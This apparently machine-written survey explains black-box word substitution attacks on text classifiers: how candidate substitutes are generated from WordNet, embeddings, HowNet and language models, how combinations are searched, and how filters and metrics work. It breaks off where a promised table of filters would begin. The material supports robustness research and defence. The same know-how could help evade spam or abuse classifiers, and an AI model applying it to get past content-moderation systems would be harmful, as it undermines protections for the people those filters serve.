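# Black-Box Word Substitution Attacks on Text Classifiers: Generating Candidates and Searching Combinations

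## Word substitution attacks and their two phases

A word substitution attack changes a few words of a text so that a text classifier, a program that sorts texts into fixed categories, mislabels it, while a human reader would still give it the original label. Researchers call the altered text an adversarial example. *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which a classifier of film reviews labels "Perfect performance by the actor" positive with 99% confidence. Replacing "Perfect" with "Spotless" changes the label to negative, with 100% confidence.

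Text classifiers filter spam and flag abusive comments, so some people have a motive to evade them. Researchers also run word substitution attacks on their own models, to measure how easily rewording causes errors and to create extra training examples. Most attacks list permitted substitutes for each word, then search combinations of these substitutes by submitting altered texts to the classifier and checking its outputs.

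### What the attacker can see

The victim model is the classifier under attack. In the black-box setting, the attacker knows nothing about the model's architecture, parameters or training data, and can only submit texts. A query is one submitted text and the model's answer to it. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Social Network Text Processing Applications* (Alsmadi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2021) defines the white-box setting as one in which the attacker also knows the model's internals.

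Black-box attackers differ in how much of the victim's output they can see. An attacker with score access, which many papers call "soft-label" access, sees the victim's probability for every label. An attacker with label-only ("hard-label") access sees just the predicted label. Suppose a swap lowers the probability of "positive" from 0.99 to 0.90. An attacker who sees scores learns that the swap helped, but one who sees only labels learns almost nothing, because the predicted label is still "positive".

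Most of the early work assumed score access. Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2026) argue in *LBA* that label-only access is more realistic, because most commercial interfaces return no confidence scores. They also argue that attackers have reason to limit their queries, since services charge for them and a long run of nearly identical texts may expose the attacker.

Attacks on image classifiers commonly follow the gradient, which shows how a small change to each pixel would raise the classifier's error. They shift many pixels by amounts too small for a viewer to notice. Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, explain why this does not carry over to text. Words are discrete, so a small step from "perfect" towards "spotless" does not produce another word. An attacker could compute gradients for the word vectors (the lists of numbers that stand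 for words inside the model) and then replace every word with a near neighbour, but the resulting sentences would look odd to a reader. White-box attacks on text use gradients to estimate which swap would do the most damage, but they still have to search over the swaps. A black-box attacker has no access to gradients, so it has to try altered texts and learn from the classifier's outputs.

### The formal problem

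Liu, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Combinatorial Optimization for Word-level Adversarial Textual Attack*, state the problem as follows. The original text is a sequence of n words, w₁ to wₙ. Each word wᵢ has a candidate set Bᵢ, the substitutes that the attack may use for it, and Bᵢ may be empty. For each position the attacker either keeps wᵢ or replaces it with one word from Bᵢ. Call the result x′ and the true label y. The usual objective under score access is to maximise

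f(x′) = 1 − p(y | x′),

where p(y | x′) is the victim's probability for the true label, and to do so with as few queries as possible. The attack can stop once another label overtakes y. With two labels that happens when f passes one half.

This is the untargeted version, in which any wrong label counts as success. A targeted attack maximises the probability of one particular wrong label. The two versions are the same when the victim classifier has only two labels, as Roth, Gao and colleagues (2021) point out in *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing*.

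An attacker with label-only access cannot observe f, so the problem must be stated differently. *OASIS* (Chen, Xiao and Liang, 2026) defines the goal as finding any x′ that receives a label other than y, subject to three limits: a maximum share of changed words, a minimum similarity to the original text, and a maximum number of queries. The similarity limit is a filter, an automatic test that a substitute or an altered text must pass. Many papers call filters "constraints".

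The candidate sets fix the number of possible texts. Position i offers |Bᵢ| + 1 options, namely the candidates and the original word. The choices at different positions are independent, so the options multiply, and one of the resulting texts is the unaltered original. The number of altered texts is therefore

(|B₁| + 1) × (|B₂| + 1) × … × (|Bₙ| + 1) − 1.

Liu and colleagues use the example "I love this movie", with the candidates "like" and "favor" for "love", and "film" and "picture" for "movie". The other two words have no candidates, so each contributes a factor of one. This gives 3 × 3 − 1 = 8 altered texts, few enough for an attacker to try them all. If each of W words has T candidates, the formula becomes (T + 1)^W − 1, which is how Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020) write it in *Searching for a Search Method*.

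*Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization* (Zang, Qi and colleagues, 2019) reports how many substitutes per word different sources supply. The thesaurus WordNet gave about 3 on SST-2, a set of short film-review sentences, and between 3 and 4 on IMDB, a set of long film reviews. HowNet, a database that labels words with basic units of meaning, gave about 11 on SST-2 and 14 on IMDB. Rounding these averages and applying them to texts of average length gives the following counts.

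| Text | Words | Candidates per word | Altered texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 sentence, WordNet | 17 | 3 | 1.7 × 10¹⁰ |
| SST-2 sentence, HowNet | 17 | 11 | 2.2 × 10¹⁸ |
| IMDB review, WordNet | 234 | 4 | 3.6 × 10¹⁶³ |
| IMDB review, HowNet | 234 | 14 | 1.6 × 10²⁷⁵ |

At a thousand queries a second, the smallest of these spaces would take about 200 days to exhaust, for one sentence of 17 words.

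The table's counts are too high because they assume that every word has the same number of candidates, which gives the largest product for a given total. In practice the numbers are uneven, and most articles and prepositions have no candidates. Many attacks also limit how many words may change. Zang and colleagues discard any text with more than 25% of its words changed, which allows four changes in a 17-word sentence. With three candidates per word, that limit reduces the number of altered texts from 17 billion to 212,415. It helps much less with the long review, where it allows 58 changes and the WordNet count stays above 10⁹⁰.

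Actual attacks explore only a tiny part of this search space. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) introduced TextFooler, an attack that used an average of 166 queries on film-review sentences of about 20 words and 1,134 on IMDB reviews when the victim was BERT, a widely used language model. An attack's results therefore depend on the search method, which determines which altered texts to query and in what order, and on the candidate sets. Longer candidate lists give the search more chances of success, but they also add more texts to search and more poor substitutes.

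### From mixed attacks to two phases

As early as 2018, *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification* (Lei, Wu and colleagues) treated an attack on text as the optimisation of a function over sets. But the attacks of 2018 and 2019 tended to combine listing candidates and searching their combinations in one procedure.

The attack of Alzantot and colleagues, for example, uses a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of altered texts and recombines the more promising ones. Its Perturb subroutine picks a word at random and finds its eight nearest neighbours among counter-fitted embeddings, which are word vectors adjusted so that synonyms lie close together and antonyms far apart. It drops neighbours beyond a set distance and keeps the four that a language model scores as fitting the context best. It then queries the victim with each of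 these and keeps the one that most raises the probability of the wrong label. This last step is search, and the steps before it generate candidates. Because the language model scores each candidate within the current, already altered sentence, the candidates for one word can depend on earlier changes to nearby words. The formal statement above simplifies this somewhat by treating the sets Bᵢ as fixed.

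TextFooler has two explicit steps, but they don't correspond to the two phases. The first step ranks the words by importance, deleting each in turn and recording how much the victim's score changes. The second, which Jin and colleagues call the "word transformer", takes the words in that order, looks up synonyms, filters them, queries the victim with the rest and picks a replacement. The second step therefore includes all of the candidate generation and much of the search.

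Zang and colleagues divided word substitution attacks into two steps, "reducing search space" and "searching for adversarial examples", and the field now mostly uses this division. Under it, Alzantot's attack uses word embeddings and a language model for the first step and a genetic algorithm for the second. A 2019 attack by Ren and colleagues uses WordNet synonyms and a greedy search, which takes the best-looking replacement at each turn. An older white-box attack skipped the first step. Separating the steps let Zang and colleagues combine three sources of candidates with three search methods, and they ran all nine resulting attacks. Liu and colleagues later stated explicitly that the optimisation algorithm does not depend on where the substitutes came from, so a better one can be used in any existing attack.

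Morris and colleagues divided attacks more finely, into four components, when they built TextAttack, an open-source library that reassembles published attacks from shared parts. The next table lists each component, TextFooler's setting for it, and the phase it belongs to.

| Component | Task | In TextFooler | Phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformation | Proposes altered texts | Swap a word for a neighbour in counter-fitted embeddings | Candidates |
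| Constraints | Reject unsuitable proposals | Limits on word distance, part of speech and sentence similarity | Candidates |
| Goal function | Scores the victim's answer and decides whether the attack has succeeded | Any wrong label | Search |
| Search method | Chooses what to query next | Greedy, in order of word importance | Search |

The transformation and the constraints together determine the search space, the set of all altered texts that the candidate sets and filters allow. Yoo and colleagues define it the same way. The goal function is harder to place, but it belongs with the search because it provides the number that the search is meant to raise and the signal to stop.

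The two phases can be interleaved. In the current version of TextAttack, the search method repeatedly submits a text and receives altered versions that have already passed the constraints. An attack can check part of speech before the first query, because that check concerns a single word. It has to apply limits on sentence similarity or the number of changed words during the search, because these depend on the combination of substitutions. These limits make the search space smaller than the product formula implies.

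Several papers also describe two stages but mean something different by them. *Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms* (Belde, Ramkumar and Rusert, 2025) calls its stages "selection", which finds the word the classifier relies on most, and "modification", which changes that word. Alsmadi and colleagues describe two older attacks, DeepWordBug and TextBugger, in the same way, and *PivotAttack* (2026) also separates choosing words from replacing them. Both stages fall mainly within the search phase. Selection queries the victim to decide which word to change. Modification draws on a candidate list (WordNet, in the case of Belde and colleagues), but it consists mostly of querying the victim with one synonym after another.

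The distinction matters when interpreting results because a new attack often changes the search method and the candidates or filters at once. Yoo and colleagues object that nobody can then tell which change raised the success rate. TextFooler's original comparison with Alzantot's attack had this flaw. TextFooler filtered altered texts with a sentence encoder (a model that turns a sentence into a vector, so that the angle between two vectors measures similarity), while Alzantot's attack filtered them with a language model. TextAttack's maintainers advise against comparing its ready-made attacks directly for the same reason.

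### Measures, datasets and victims

The attack success rate is the share of attacked texts for which the attack finds a version that fools the victim. Researchers normally attack only texts that the victim first classified correctly, since it already gets the others wrong. Some papers instead report after-attack accuracy, which *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) defines as the victim's accuracy after all successful changes are applied. Belde and colleagues calculate the success rate from this figure by dividing the drop in accuracy by the original accuracy. For instance, TextFooler lowered BERT's accuracy on a set of film-review sentences from 86.0% to 11.5%, so its success rate was 74.5 / 86.0, or about 87%.

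Studies usually measure an attack's efficiency by the average number of queries it makes per text. Belde and colleagues average over successful attacks only, which leaves out the queries made on texts that the classifier still labeled correctly. Other studies set a query limit in advance and report the success rate within it.

The modification rate is the share of words in a text that the attack changed. An attack is valid if human readers still give the altered text its original label, which no automatic measure can determine conclusively. Zang and colleagues give the example of a classifier that predicts gender. Changing "she" to "he" may flip its prediction, but the correct label changes too, so the attack is invalid. Validity scores need a baseline because annotators in the same study agreed with the official label on only 90% of the unaltered SST-2 texts. A score somewhat below 100%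 therefore partly reflects disagreement that existed before the attack.

Six datasets recur in this literature. The lengths below are from Jin and colleagues, except for SST-2's, which is from Zang and colleagues.

| Dataset | Texts and labels | Average words |
|---|---|---|
| IMDB | Long film reviews, positive or negative | 215 |
| Yelp | Reviews of businesses, positive or negative | 152 |
| MR | Single sentences from film reviews, positive or negative; also called Rotten Tomatoes | 20 |
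| SST-2 | Short film-review sentences, positive or negative | 17 |
| AG News | News items: world, sports, business, or science and technology | 43 |
| SNLI | Sentence pairs: the first entails the second, contradicts it, or neither | 8 |

These averages vary with the dataset version and the counting method. Zang and colleagues give 234 words for IMDB. Chen and colleagues give 8 words for SST-2, but their version has about 70,000 training texts, while the one Zang and colleagues used has 6,920. On SNLI, attackers usually alter only the second sentence. Short texts are easier to search but harder to attack because they offer few words to change. Alzantot and colleagues succeeded on 97% of IMDB reviews but only 70% of SNLI pairs, and attributed the difference to length.

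Most of the controlled comparisons use an LSTM and BERT as victim models. An LSTM is a recurrent neural network that reads a text word by word and keeps a memory of what it has read. BERT, from 2018, is a larger network that first learned to predict hidden words from the words around them. Researchers then train it further on the classification task. The version that Jin and colleagues attacked has 110 million parameters. Recent papers add large language models, among them Llama 3 (Belde and colleagues), Qwen2.5 (Chen and colleagues) and GPT-4o (Guo and colleagues).

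## Where the candidate words come from

Attackers have taken candidate words from a thesaurus, a database of word meanings, lists of words with nearby vectors, and the predictions of language models. A word's thesaurus entry and its list of words with nearby vectors are the same in every text, so an attacker can prepare them once, but a language model's suggestions depend on the surrounding words. Some recent attacks also train the language model on the outputs of the classifier under attack, so the candidates depend on that classifier too.

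### WordNet synonyms

WordNet lists the senses of each English word and gives a set of synonyms for each sense. Ren, Deng and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency*, used WordNet in an attack called PWWS. The attack looks up one word at a time and takes every synonym that WordNet lists for it under any sense. In film reviews, it replaced "funny" with "laughable", and "hilarious" with "uproarious". In news items, it replaced "nuclear" with "atomic".

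WordNet has no synonyms for many proper nouns, so PWWS adds one candidate for each named entity, such as a person, place or organisation. For a business story, the candidate is the dataset's most frequent name of the same type that occurs in no business story, so a place can only replace a place. This rule favours names that are typical of other labels. A reader might reasonably relabel a business story once it names a company that otherwise appears only in sports news, although Ren and colleagues describe the change in meaning as slight. The rule also needs labelled texts from the same domain, which a strict black-box attacker may not have.

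Candidates are often synonyms for the wrong sense of a word. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, discuss the review sentence "I highly recommend it". WordNet lists only "commend" as a synonym for "recommend" in the sense of expressing a good opinion, and lists "urge" and "advocate" for the sense of pushing for something. PWWS pools the two sets, so it may try "I highly urge it". Chiang and Lee advise attackers to identify the sense first and use only its synonyms, which would shorten lists that are already short.

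Looking up one word at a time also breaks fixed phrases. In *Bigram and Unigram Based Text Attack via Adaptive Monotonic Heuristic Search*, Yang, Liu and colleagues give the examples of "high school" becoming "tall school" and "New York" becoming "Fresh York". Their attack, BU-MHS, looks up each pair of adjacent words first. If the pair has synonyms, such as "secondary school" for "high school", the attack uses those and skips the separate lookups. In one case, it replaced "information technology" with "computer science" in "The strategic value of information technology is flawed", and a news classifier's label changed from science and technology to business. Pair substitutes can also be inexact. The paper's examples include "data mining" for "machine learning", which is a related field rather than a synonym.

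### Nearest neighbours in counter-fitted embeddings

Word embeddings place words that occur in similar contexts close together, so every word in the vocabulary has neighbours, even if WordNet lists no synonym for it. But antonyms also occur in similar contexts. In GloVe, a widely used set of word vectors, the nearest neighbours of "expensive" are "pricey", "cheaper" and "costly", according to Yang and colleagues. Counter-fitted embeddings correct this by keeping antonyms apart.

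An attacker has to choose how many neighbours to take and how distant they may be. Alzantot and colleagues set the limit for their eight neighbours at a Euclidean (straight-line) distance of 0.5. Jin and colleagues let TextFooler take up to 50 neighbours with a cosine similarity above 0.7, where 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction. The two limits use different scales, but for vectors of length one they are related by

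distance² = 2 − 2 × cosine similarity,

so a distance of 0.5 corresponds to a cosine similarity of 0.875. If the vectors have unit length, then, TextFooler admits more words than Alzantot's attack and also more distant ones. Jin and colleagues settled on their values by experiment. They note that a longer list or a lower threshold gives more varied candidates but moves the altered text further from the original meaning.

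Reimplementing an attack can change these details. The version of Alzantot's attack in TextAttack, the library by Morris and colleagues, applies the limit of 0.5 to a squared distance, so its candidate sets may differ from those of the original. It also forbids changing the same word twice, a rule that the original description does not include. Without this rule, repeated substitutions could replace a word with one beyond the distance limit from the word in the original text.

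Many of the resulting swaps are good. Alzantot's attack changed "terrible acting" to "horrific acting" and "kids" to "youngsters". The typical failure arises because each spelling has only one vector, even if it has several meanings. In *BAE*, Garg and Ramakrishnan (2020) give the sentence "The restaurant service was poor", where a synonym lookup may return "broke" because "poor" can also mean short of money. They also show TextFooler turning "Our server was great and we had perfect service" into "Our server was tremendous and we assumed faultless services", and "This film offers many delights" into "This flick citations disparate revel". The second example replaces the verb with a noun, even though TextFooler checks parts of speech. Garg and Ramakrishnan had a reason to pick bad cases because they were proposing a rival attack, but using one vector per spelling would produce errors of this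 kind.

Attackers still use word vectors. In *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text*, Singh, Brownlee and Elawady (2026) present GAversary, a genetic algorithm that takes replacement words from GloVe whenever it mutates a text. Alzantot's genetic attack was already drawing its mutations from counter-fitted GloVe vectors in 2018, though Singh and colleagues describe the use of GloVe as the difference between GAversary and earlier genetic attacks.

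### HowNet sememes

HowNet labels each sense of more than 100,000 English and Chinese words with sememes, which are units of meaning from a set of about 2,000. Zang and colleagues let one word replace another if the two have the same part of speech and some sense of one has the same sememes as some sense of the other. Their attack changes only nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs. It looks up each word's dictionary form, then inflects the substitute to match the original, so a plural noun gets a plural substitute.

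Zang and colleagues compare the average number of substitutes per word under this rule with the averages for WordNet and for Alzantot's method, which combines embeddings and a language model.

| Source | IMDB | SST-2 | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings with language model | 3.44 | 3.27 | 3.42 |
| WordNet synonyms | 3.55 | 3.08 | 3.14 |
| HowNet sememes | 13.92 | 10.97 | 12.87 |

The WordNet and HowNet figures reflect what the databases contain, but the embedding figure depends on the settings. An attacker can relax the limits to get more neighbours, but this lowers quality. When Zang and colleagues relaxed them, the share of successful attacks on BERT that were valid fell from 74.5% to 56.5% on SST-2.

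The three sources differ in the substitutes they offer for "pie" in this sentence from SST-2: "She breaks the pie dish and screams out that she is not handicapped." WordNet had no synonym. The embedding method returned "tart", "pizza", "apple", "shoemaker", "cake" and "cheesecake". HowNet returned 63 words, including "cheese", "popcorn", "ham", "cream", "cake", "pizza", "chocolate" and "break", which may be a typo for "bread".

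Zang and colleagues argue that words with the same sememes should have the same meaning, and they regard many of the 63 substitutes for "pie" as appropriate. Most of those they list are better described as other foods. The annotation seems to record that a pie is food without distinguishing it from ham or popcorn. Changing "pie" to "ham" can still be a valid attack on a sentiment classifier, because it doesn't change the sentence's sentiment. If the classifier sorted recipes by type of dish, the same swap could change the correct label.

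The rule shares PWWS's weakness, because a match on any one sense is enough. Yang and colleagues loosen the rule further in BU-MHS. They pool HowNet's candidates with WordNet's and accept any word that shares at least one sememe with the original. HowNet's sememes for "apple" include "fruit" and "computer", so a word with either qualifies if its part of speech fits. In the sentence about information technology, the highest-scoring candidate for "value" was "love".

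### Masked language models

For each position in a text, a masked language model gives a probability for every entry in its vocabulary. BERT's vocabulary has 30,522 entries. An attacker can take the most probable entries at a position as candidates to replace the word there. Unlike a list from a thesaurus or an embedding, this list reflects the context. The attacker runs the model privately, so getting its predictions requires no queries to the victim.

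There are two ways to obtain the predictions, and they give different candidates. The attacker can mask the word, so that the model predicts it from the rest of the sentence alone. The candidates then fit the context but may have nothing to do with the original word. In Garg and Ramakrishnan's example, "the food was good", BERT may well predict "bad" when "good" is masked. Alternatively, the attacker can feed in the intact sentence and take the predictions at the word's position. Because the input then includes the original word, the predictions tend to be more closely related to it.

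*BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) gives the model the intact sentence instead of masking the word to be replaced, for two reasons. If "cat" is masked in "I like the cat", the model cannot recover the original word, and "dog" is just as fluent. Masking is also slower, because each masked word requires a new run of the model, while a single run on the intact sentence yields candidates for every position. Using the intact sentence may only slightly improve how well candidates preserve meaning. Chiang and Lee found that, of 30 candidates, an average of 0.72 were WordNet synonyms with the intact sentence and 0.44 with masking.

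Later papers often confuse how BERT-Attack and BAE, the attack by Garg and Ramakrishnan, generate candidates. According to the original papers, BAE masks the word, while BERT-Attack feeds in the intact sentence. Chiang and Lee reverse the two, and the 2020 paper on CLARE, a third attack of this kind, also says that BERT-Attack masks the word and then fills it in. The confusion may come from the way the attacks rank words by importance. BERT-Attack masks words for this ranking, whereas BAE deletes them, as TextFooler does, and uses the mask only to find candidates. Chiang and Lee labelled their measurements by method, so the numbers are still valid, but their results for masking apply to BAE and those for the intact sentence apply to BERT-Attack.

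*Contextualized Perturbation for Textual Adversarial Attack* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) introduced CLARE, which uses a smaller version of RoBERTa, a successor to BERT.

| Attack | Word hidden? | Text given to the language model | Predictions kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Attack | No | Original text, in one run | The K most probable, without stop words; for sentiment tasks, also without antonyms |
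| BAE | Yes | Current text, with earlier changes, once per word | From the 50 most probable, those with the same part of speech and a sentence similarity of at least 0.8 |
| CLARE | Yes | Original text, once per position and type of edit | All that exceed a probability threshold and a similarity threshold |

The property in the third column affects how well an attack fits the formal problem, in which each word has a fixed candidate set. BERT-Attack fits it closely because its lists exist before the first substitution. But a candidate that suits the original sentence may clash with a neighbouring word that the attack has since changed. BAE avoids such clashes by running BERT again on the altered text. As in Alzantot's attack, the candidates for a word then depend on earlier substitutions, so the search space cannot be listed in advance.

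BERT-Attack needs an extra step for rare words, because BERT splits them into several pieces. If a word has t pieces and the attack keeps K predictions for each, there are K^t combinations, or 64,000 when K = 40 and t = 3. The attack uses BERT to score how natural each combination is and keeps the best K. This step made the attack slightly stronger, lowering BERT's accuracy on Yelp reviews to 5.1%, compared with 7.1% when the attack skipped these words.

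Li and colleagues found that BERT-Attack succeeds more often as K grows. When they discarded improbable predictions on IMDB, the average number of queries fell only from 454 to 440, and the BERT classifier's accuracy after the attack rose from 11.4% to 12.4%. This suggests that the improbable candidates sometimes fooled the classifier when others did not.

Suggesting antonyms is the main failure of masked models with either kind of input, because opposites fit the same contexts. For sentiment classification, BERT-Attack filters out antonyms with a synonym dictionary, so even this attack relies partly on a fixed list. Li and colleagues concede that some antonyms and irrelevant words remain. Other candidates are close in meaning but odd in use. For example, the attack changed "I highly recommend it" to "I inordinately recommend it". Li and colleagues expect the method to work worse on very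 short texts, which give the model little context, and suggest adding ordinary synonyms for those texts.

Taking a fixed list and discarding words that do not fit appears to be less effective than generating candidates with a masked language model. In the CLARE paper, Li and colleagues added a language model filter to TextFooler and compared it with BERT-Attack on Yelp. The altered texts were about equally fluent by an automatic measure, but the filtered TextFooler succeeded on 34% of texts and BERT-Attack on 72%. A masked model can supply fitting words that are missing from the fixed list, which a filter cannot do. The two attacks differ in other ways too, so the list of candidates may not account for the whole gap.

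Garg and Ramakrishnan suspect that a BERT proposer is less effective against a classifier built from the same pre-trained network, because TextFooler sometimes beat the replacement-only version of BAE when the victim was BERT. BERT-Attack's high success against BERT counts against this explanation, or at least shows that any such disadvantage is not severe.

BAE and CLARE can insert words as well as replace them. BAE can insert a word to the left or right of an existing one, and CLARE can insert a word at any position, as in changing "I recommend" to "I highly recommend". CLARE can also merge two adjacent words into one, for example "New York" into "York". It applies at most one edit at each position, which can be a replacement, an insertion or a merge. Insertions and merges change the length of the text, so the formula that multiplies the number of options for each word no longer gives the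 size of the search space. They also allow changes in meaning that a synonym rule would exclude, since an inserted word has no original word to be compared with.

### Generators that learn from attacks

The sources described so far produce the same candidates for every classifier. But an attacker can train a language model on successful attacks, since these give evidence about which substitutes work.

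Li, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Text Generation by Search and Learning*, did this in a framework called ATGSL. It begins with an ordinary attack that pools candidates from WordNet and HowNet and searches them by simulated annealing, a method that sometimes accepts a worse text in order to escape a dead end. The framework saves the altered texts that fooled the victim and masks the substituted words in them. It then trains BERT to fill the gaps with the words that the search had chosen. BERT receives the original text together with the masked one, so it has the information that plain masking throws away. The training loss at each gap is

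−log p(v | original text, masked text),

where v is the word that the search had put there. The loss is small when BERT gives that word a high probability.

To attack a new text, ATGSL picks several positions at random, masks them together and takes BERT's top predictions for each. With t predictions at each of m positions, there are t^m combinations. The attack ranks these by their similarity to the original text, queries the victim classifier with the few most similar and keeps the most damaging one.

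An experiment attacking BERT on MR, the dataset of single review sentences, shows what the training adds. The fixed-list row uses simulated annealing, and the other two rows share one search procedure.

| Source of candidates | Success rate | Queries per text | Similarity to original |
|---|---|---|---|
| WordNet and HowNet | 94.1% | 72 | 0.85 |
| BERT without the training | 86.3% | 63 | 0.63 |
| BERT trained on attack results | 97.4% | 43 | 0.79 |

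The cleaner comparison is between the two versions of BERT, where training improved every measure. Compared with the fixed lists, the trained model saved 29 queries per text but gave up some similarity. The 43 queries also exclude those used in training, which Li and colleagues report as an average of 55. If that figure is per training text, the attacker saves queries overall only after attacking about twice as many texts as the training used. Reusing the model on another dataset helps, and one trained on IMDB still succeeded in 85.4% of attacks on MR with BERT as the victim. On IMDB, the fixed lists did slightly better, with a success rate of 95.4% against 94.3%. Li and colleagues attribute ATGSL's weakness on long texts to a lack of training data.

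ATGSL's third variant mixes the two phases more thoroughly. It runs simulated annealing over the fixed lists, and when the search gets stuck, the trained model supplies a new altered text to continue from.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RL-ATTACK*, dispense with the thesaurus altogether. Their attacker is again BERT, with all but 0.6 million of its 109.5 million parameters frozen. Training uses reinforcement learning, in which a model tries actions and receives a numerical reward for each. The attacker picks random positions in a training text, samples new words for them from BERT's predictions and queries the victim with the result. The reward is

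r = α × [p(y | x) − p(y | x′)] + (1 − α) × sim(x, x′),

where x is the original text, x′ the altered one, y the true label, and sim the similarity given by a sentence encoder. The update adjusts the probabilities of the sampled words in proportion to the reward. When α is 1, words that lowered the victim's score for the true label become more probable and words that raised it become less so. To attack a new text, RL-ATTACK ranks the words by importance, takes the trained model's 40 most probable candidates for each of the top three, and tries them greedily.

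The most informative comparison is with the same attack before training. The table gives the accuracy of a BERT victim after each attack. MNLI is a dataset of sentence pairs like SNLI, but from more varied sources. Its mismatched part comes from types of text absent from the training data.

| Dataset | Untrained: accuracy | Trained: accuracy | Untrained: queries | Trained: queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
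| SNLI | 5.73% | 2.03% | 18 | 13 |
| MNLI, matched | 3.00% | 0.90% | 14 | 15 |
| MNLI, mismatched | 2.10% | 0.80% | 32 | 16 |

Training lowered accuracy on all three by more than twice the reported standard errors, but it did not always reduce the number of queries. The comparison with BERT-Attack is less reliable because Chen and colleagues give BERT-Attack's result on SNLI as 5.73%, the same figure as for their own untrained model, while the BERT-Attack paper reports 7.4%.

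RL-ATTACK restricts its candidates much less than the older attacks do. Chen and colleagues set α to 1 in the final version, so similarity carried no weight in training, and they applied no grammar filter. In their example, the attack replaced the full stop after "people" with the letter "g", and the resulting "peopleg", which is closer to a typing error than a synonym, changed the victim model's output from entailment to neutral. The altered texts still score fairly well on automatic similarity measures, partly because the attack changes only about 3% to 5% of the text. Some of RL-ATTACK's advantage over TextFooler may therefore come from not requiring substitutes to keep the meaning.

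Query counts per text can also understate how many queries a learned generator needs. RL-ATTACK uses the victim's scores during training to shape its candidate lists, so part of the search is done before it attacks a given text. Its 13 to 16 queries per text exclude those training queries. Chen and colleagues argue that this hardly matters because they train against cheap offline models. That holds for an attacker who has a private copy of the victim or a close stand-in, but one who can reach the victim only through a paid service would have to count every training query.

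### Large language models as proposers

An instruction-following large language model could replace any of these sources. The attacker would give it the whole text, mark one word and ask for substitutes that keep its meaning in that sentence. This addresses WordNet's error of offering synonyms for the wrong sense and masked models' error of offering antonyms, because the request can specify the meaning to keep, while a fixed list or a masked prediction does not. The model could also suggest phrases, as BU-MHS does for pairs of words.

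Prompting a model for substitutes would have its own drawbacks. Its answers can vary between runs, so two experimenters using the same prompt might search different candidate sets. If the prompt also includes the victim classifier's scores and asks for a text that will fool the classifier, the model is choosing combinations as well as listing substitutes, so generating candidates and searching combinations are no longer separate phases. A fair test would keep the search and the filters fixed and change only the proposer, as in ATGSL's comparison of trained and untrained BERT.

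## Filtering the candidates

Every source of candidates returns some words that would change the meaning of the text or break its grammar, so most attacks add filters. A filter runs on the attacker's own machine and uses no queries. It can have a large effect on the success rate, because a loose filter leaves more texts for the search to try, including texts that the victim model classifies differently only because their meaning has changed. Some filters test a single substitute, and others test the whole altered text.

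### Filters on single words

A stop-word filter prevents changes to very common words. TextFooler's list, which Jin and colleagues took from two language-processing libraries, includes "the", "when" and "none". Replacing such words tends to ruin the grammar. For a similar reason, Alzantot's attack does not replace articles or prepositions.

A part-of-speech filter uses a program called a tagger to label each word as a noun, verb and so on, and rejects a substitute whose label differs from the original word's. TextFooler's paper describes the rule this way, but TextAttack's version also lets nouns and verbs replace each other. If the original TextFooler program did the same, that would explain how the noun "citations" could replace the verb "offers" in Garg and Ramakrishnan's example. Even a strict filter misses some errors. "Recommend" and "recommends" are both verbs, so a filter with coarse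 labels will allow a swap that breaks agreement with the subject. In *Rethinking Word-level Adversarial Attack*, Zhan, Yang and colleagues (2024) found that altered texts contained more grammar errors with a part-of-speech filter than without one.

A word-vector filter sets a minimum cosine similarity between the original word and its substitute, usually in the counter-fitted embeddings. The thresholds differ between papers and code. Jin and colleagues give 0.7 for TextFooler, but TextAttack's maintainers examined the released code and concluded that it uses 0.5. For Alzantot's attack, the published distance limit is equivalent to a cosine of 0.875 for vectors of length one. TextAttack applies the limit to the squared distance, which lowers the cosine to 0.75, the figure that Morris and colleagues give. The filter also needs a vector for both words, so Yoo and colleagues left it out when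 they took candidates from WordNet and HowNet, since some of those substitutes might have no vector.

### Filters on the whole text

A sentence-encoder filter rejects an altered text if its vector is too far from the original's. Most attacks use the Universal Sentence Encoder, or USE, which Google researchers released in 2018. The usual measure is the cosine of the angle θ between the vectors. Some programs use the angular similarity instead, which is

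1 − θ / π,

with θ in radians.

BERTScore compares two texts word by word, using a language model to assign each word a vector that depends on its context. It matches each word of the original with the most similar word in the altered text and averages these similarities to get the recall. Matching in the other direction gives the precision. The score is usually F1, the harmonic mean of the two. Yoo and colleagues required a score of at least 0.9.

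Unchanged words match almost perfectly, so BERTScore stays high when an attack changes few words. In a 20-word sentence with one swap, if the 19 unchanged words scored 1 and the new word scored 0.5, the result would be 0.975. *Breaking the Reviewer* (2025) applied TextFooler and BERT-Attack to research papers and reported scores above 0.98 with modification rates of roughly 7% to 14%, measured in characters. It treats these scores as a sign that the meaning survived, but they are weak evidence because most of each paper's text was unchanged.

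A grammar filter rejects texts that contain errors the original did not have. The usual tool is LanguageTool, an open-source proofreader. According to Morris and colleagues, it combines thousands of hand-written rules with statistics on rare word sequences and a language model for commonly confused words. For instance, it flags "a grates, lanky flick" because "a" should not precede a plural. It works less well on MR, whose texts are in lower case and split into separate words and punctuation marks.

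Language models can also filter for fluency. Perplexity measures how surprising a text of n words is to such a model:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × Σ log p(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁)).

Perplexity is lower for more predictable text. Alzantot's attack sets no maximum perplexity and instead keeps the best four of up to eight neighbours. It may therefore keep four bad words when all eight are bad, or discard four good ones when all eight are good.

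Finally, many attacks cap the modification rate. Alzantot and colleagues allowed changes to up to 20% of the words in IMDB reviews and 25% in SNLI sentences. They had shortened the reviews to 100 words, so they could change at most 20 words in a review and two in a typical nine-word SNLI sentence. They note that a higher cap would raise the success rate and lower the average quality.

The table shows how Chiang and Lee list the similarity filters of several attacks. A2T is a 2021 attack by Yoo and Qi.

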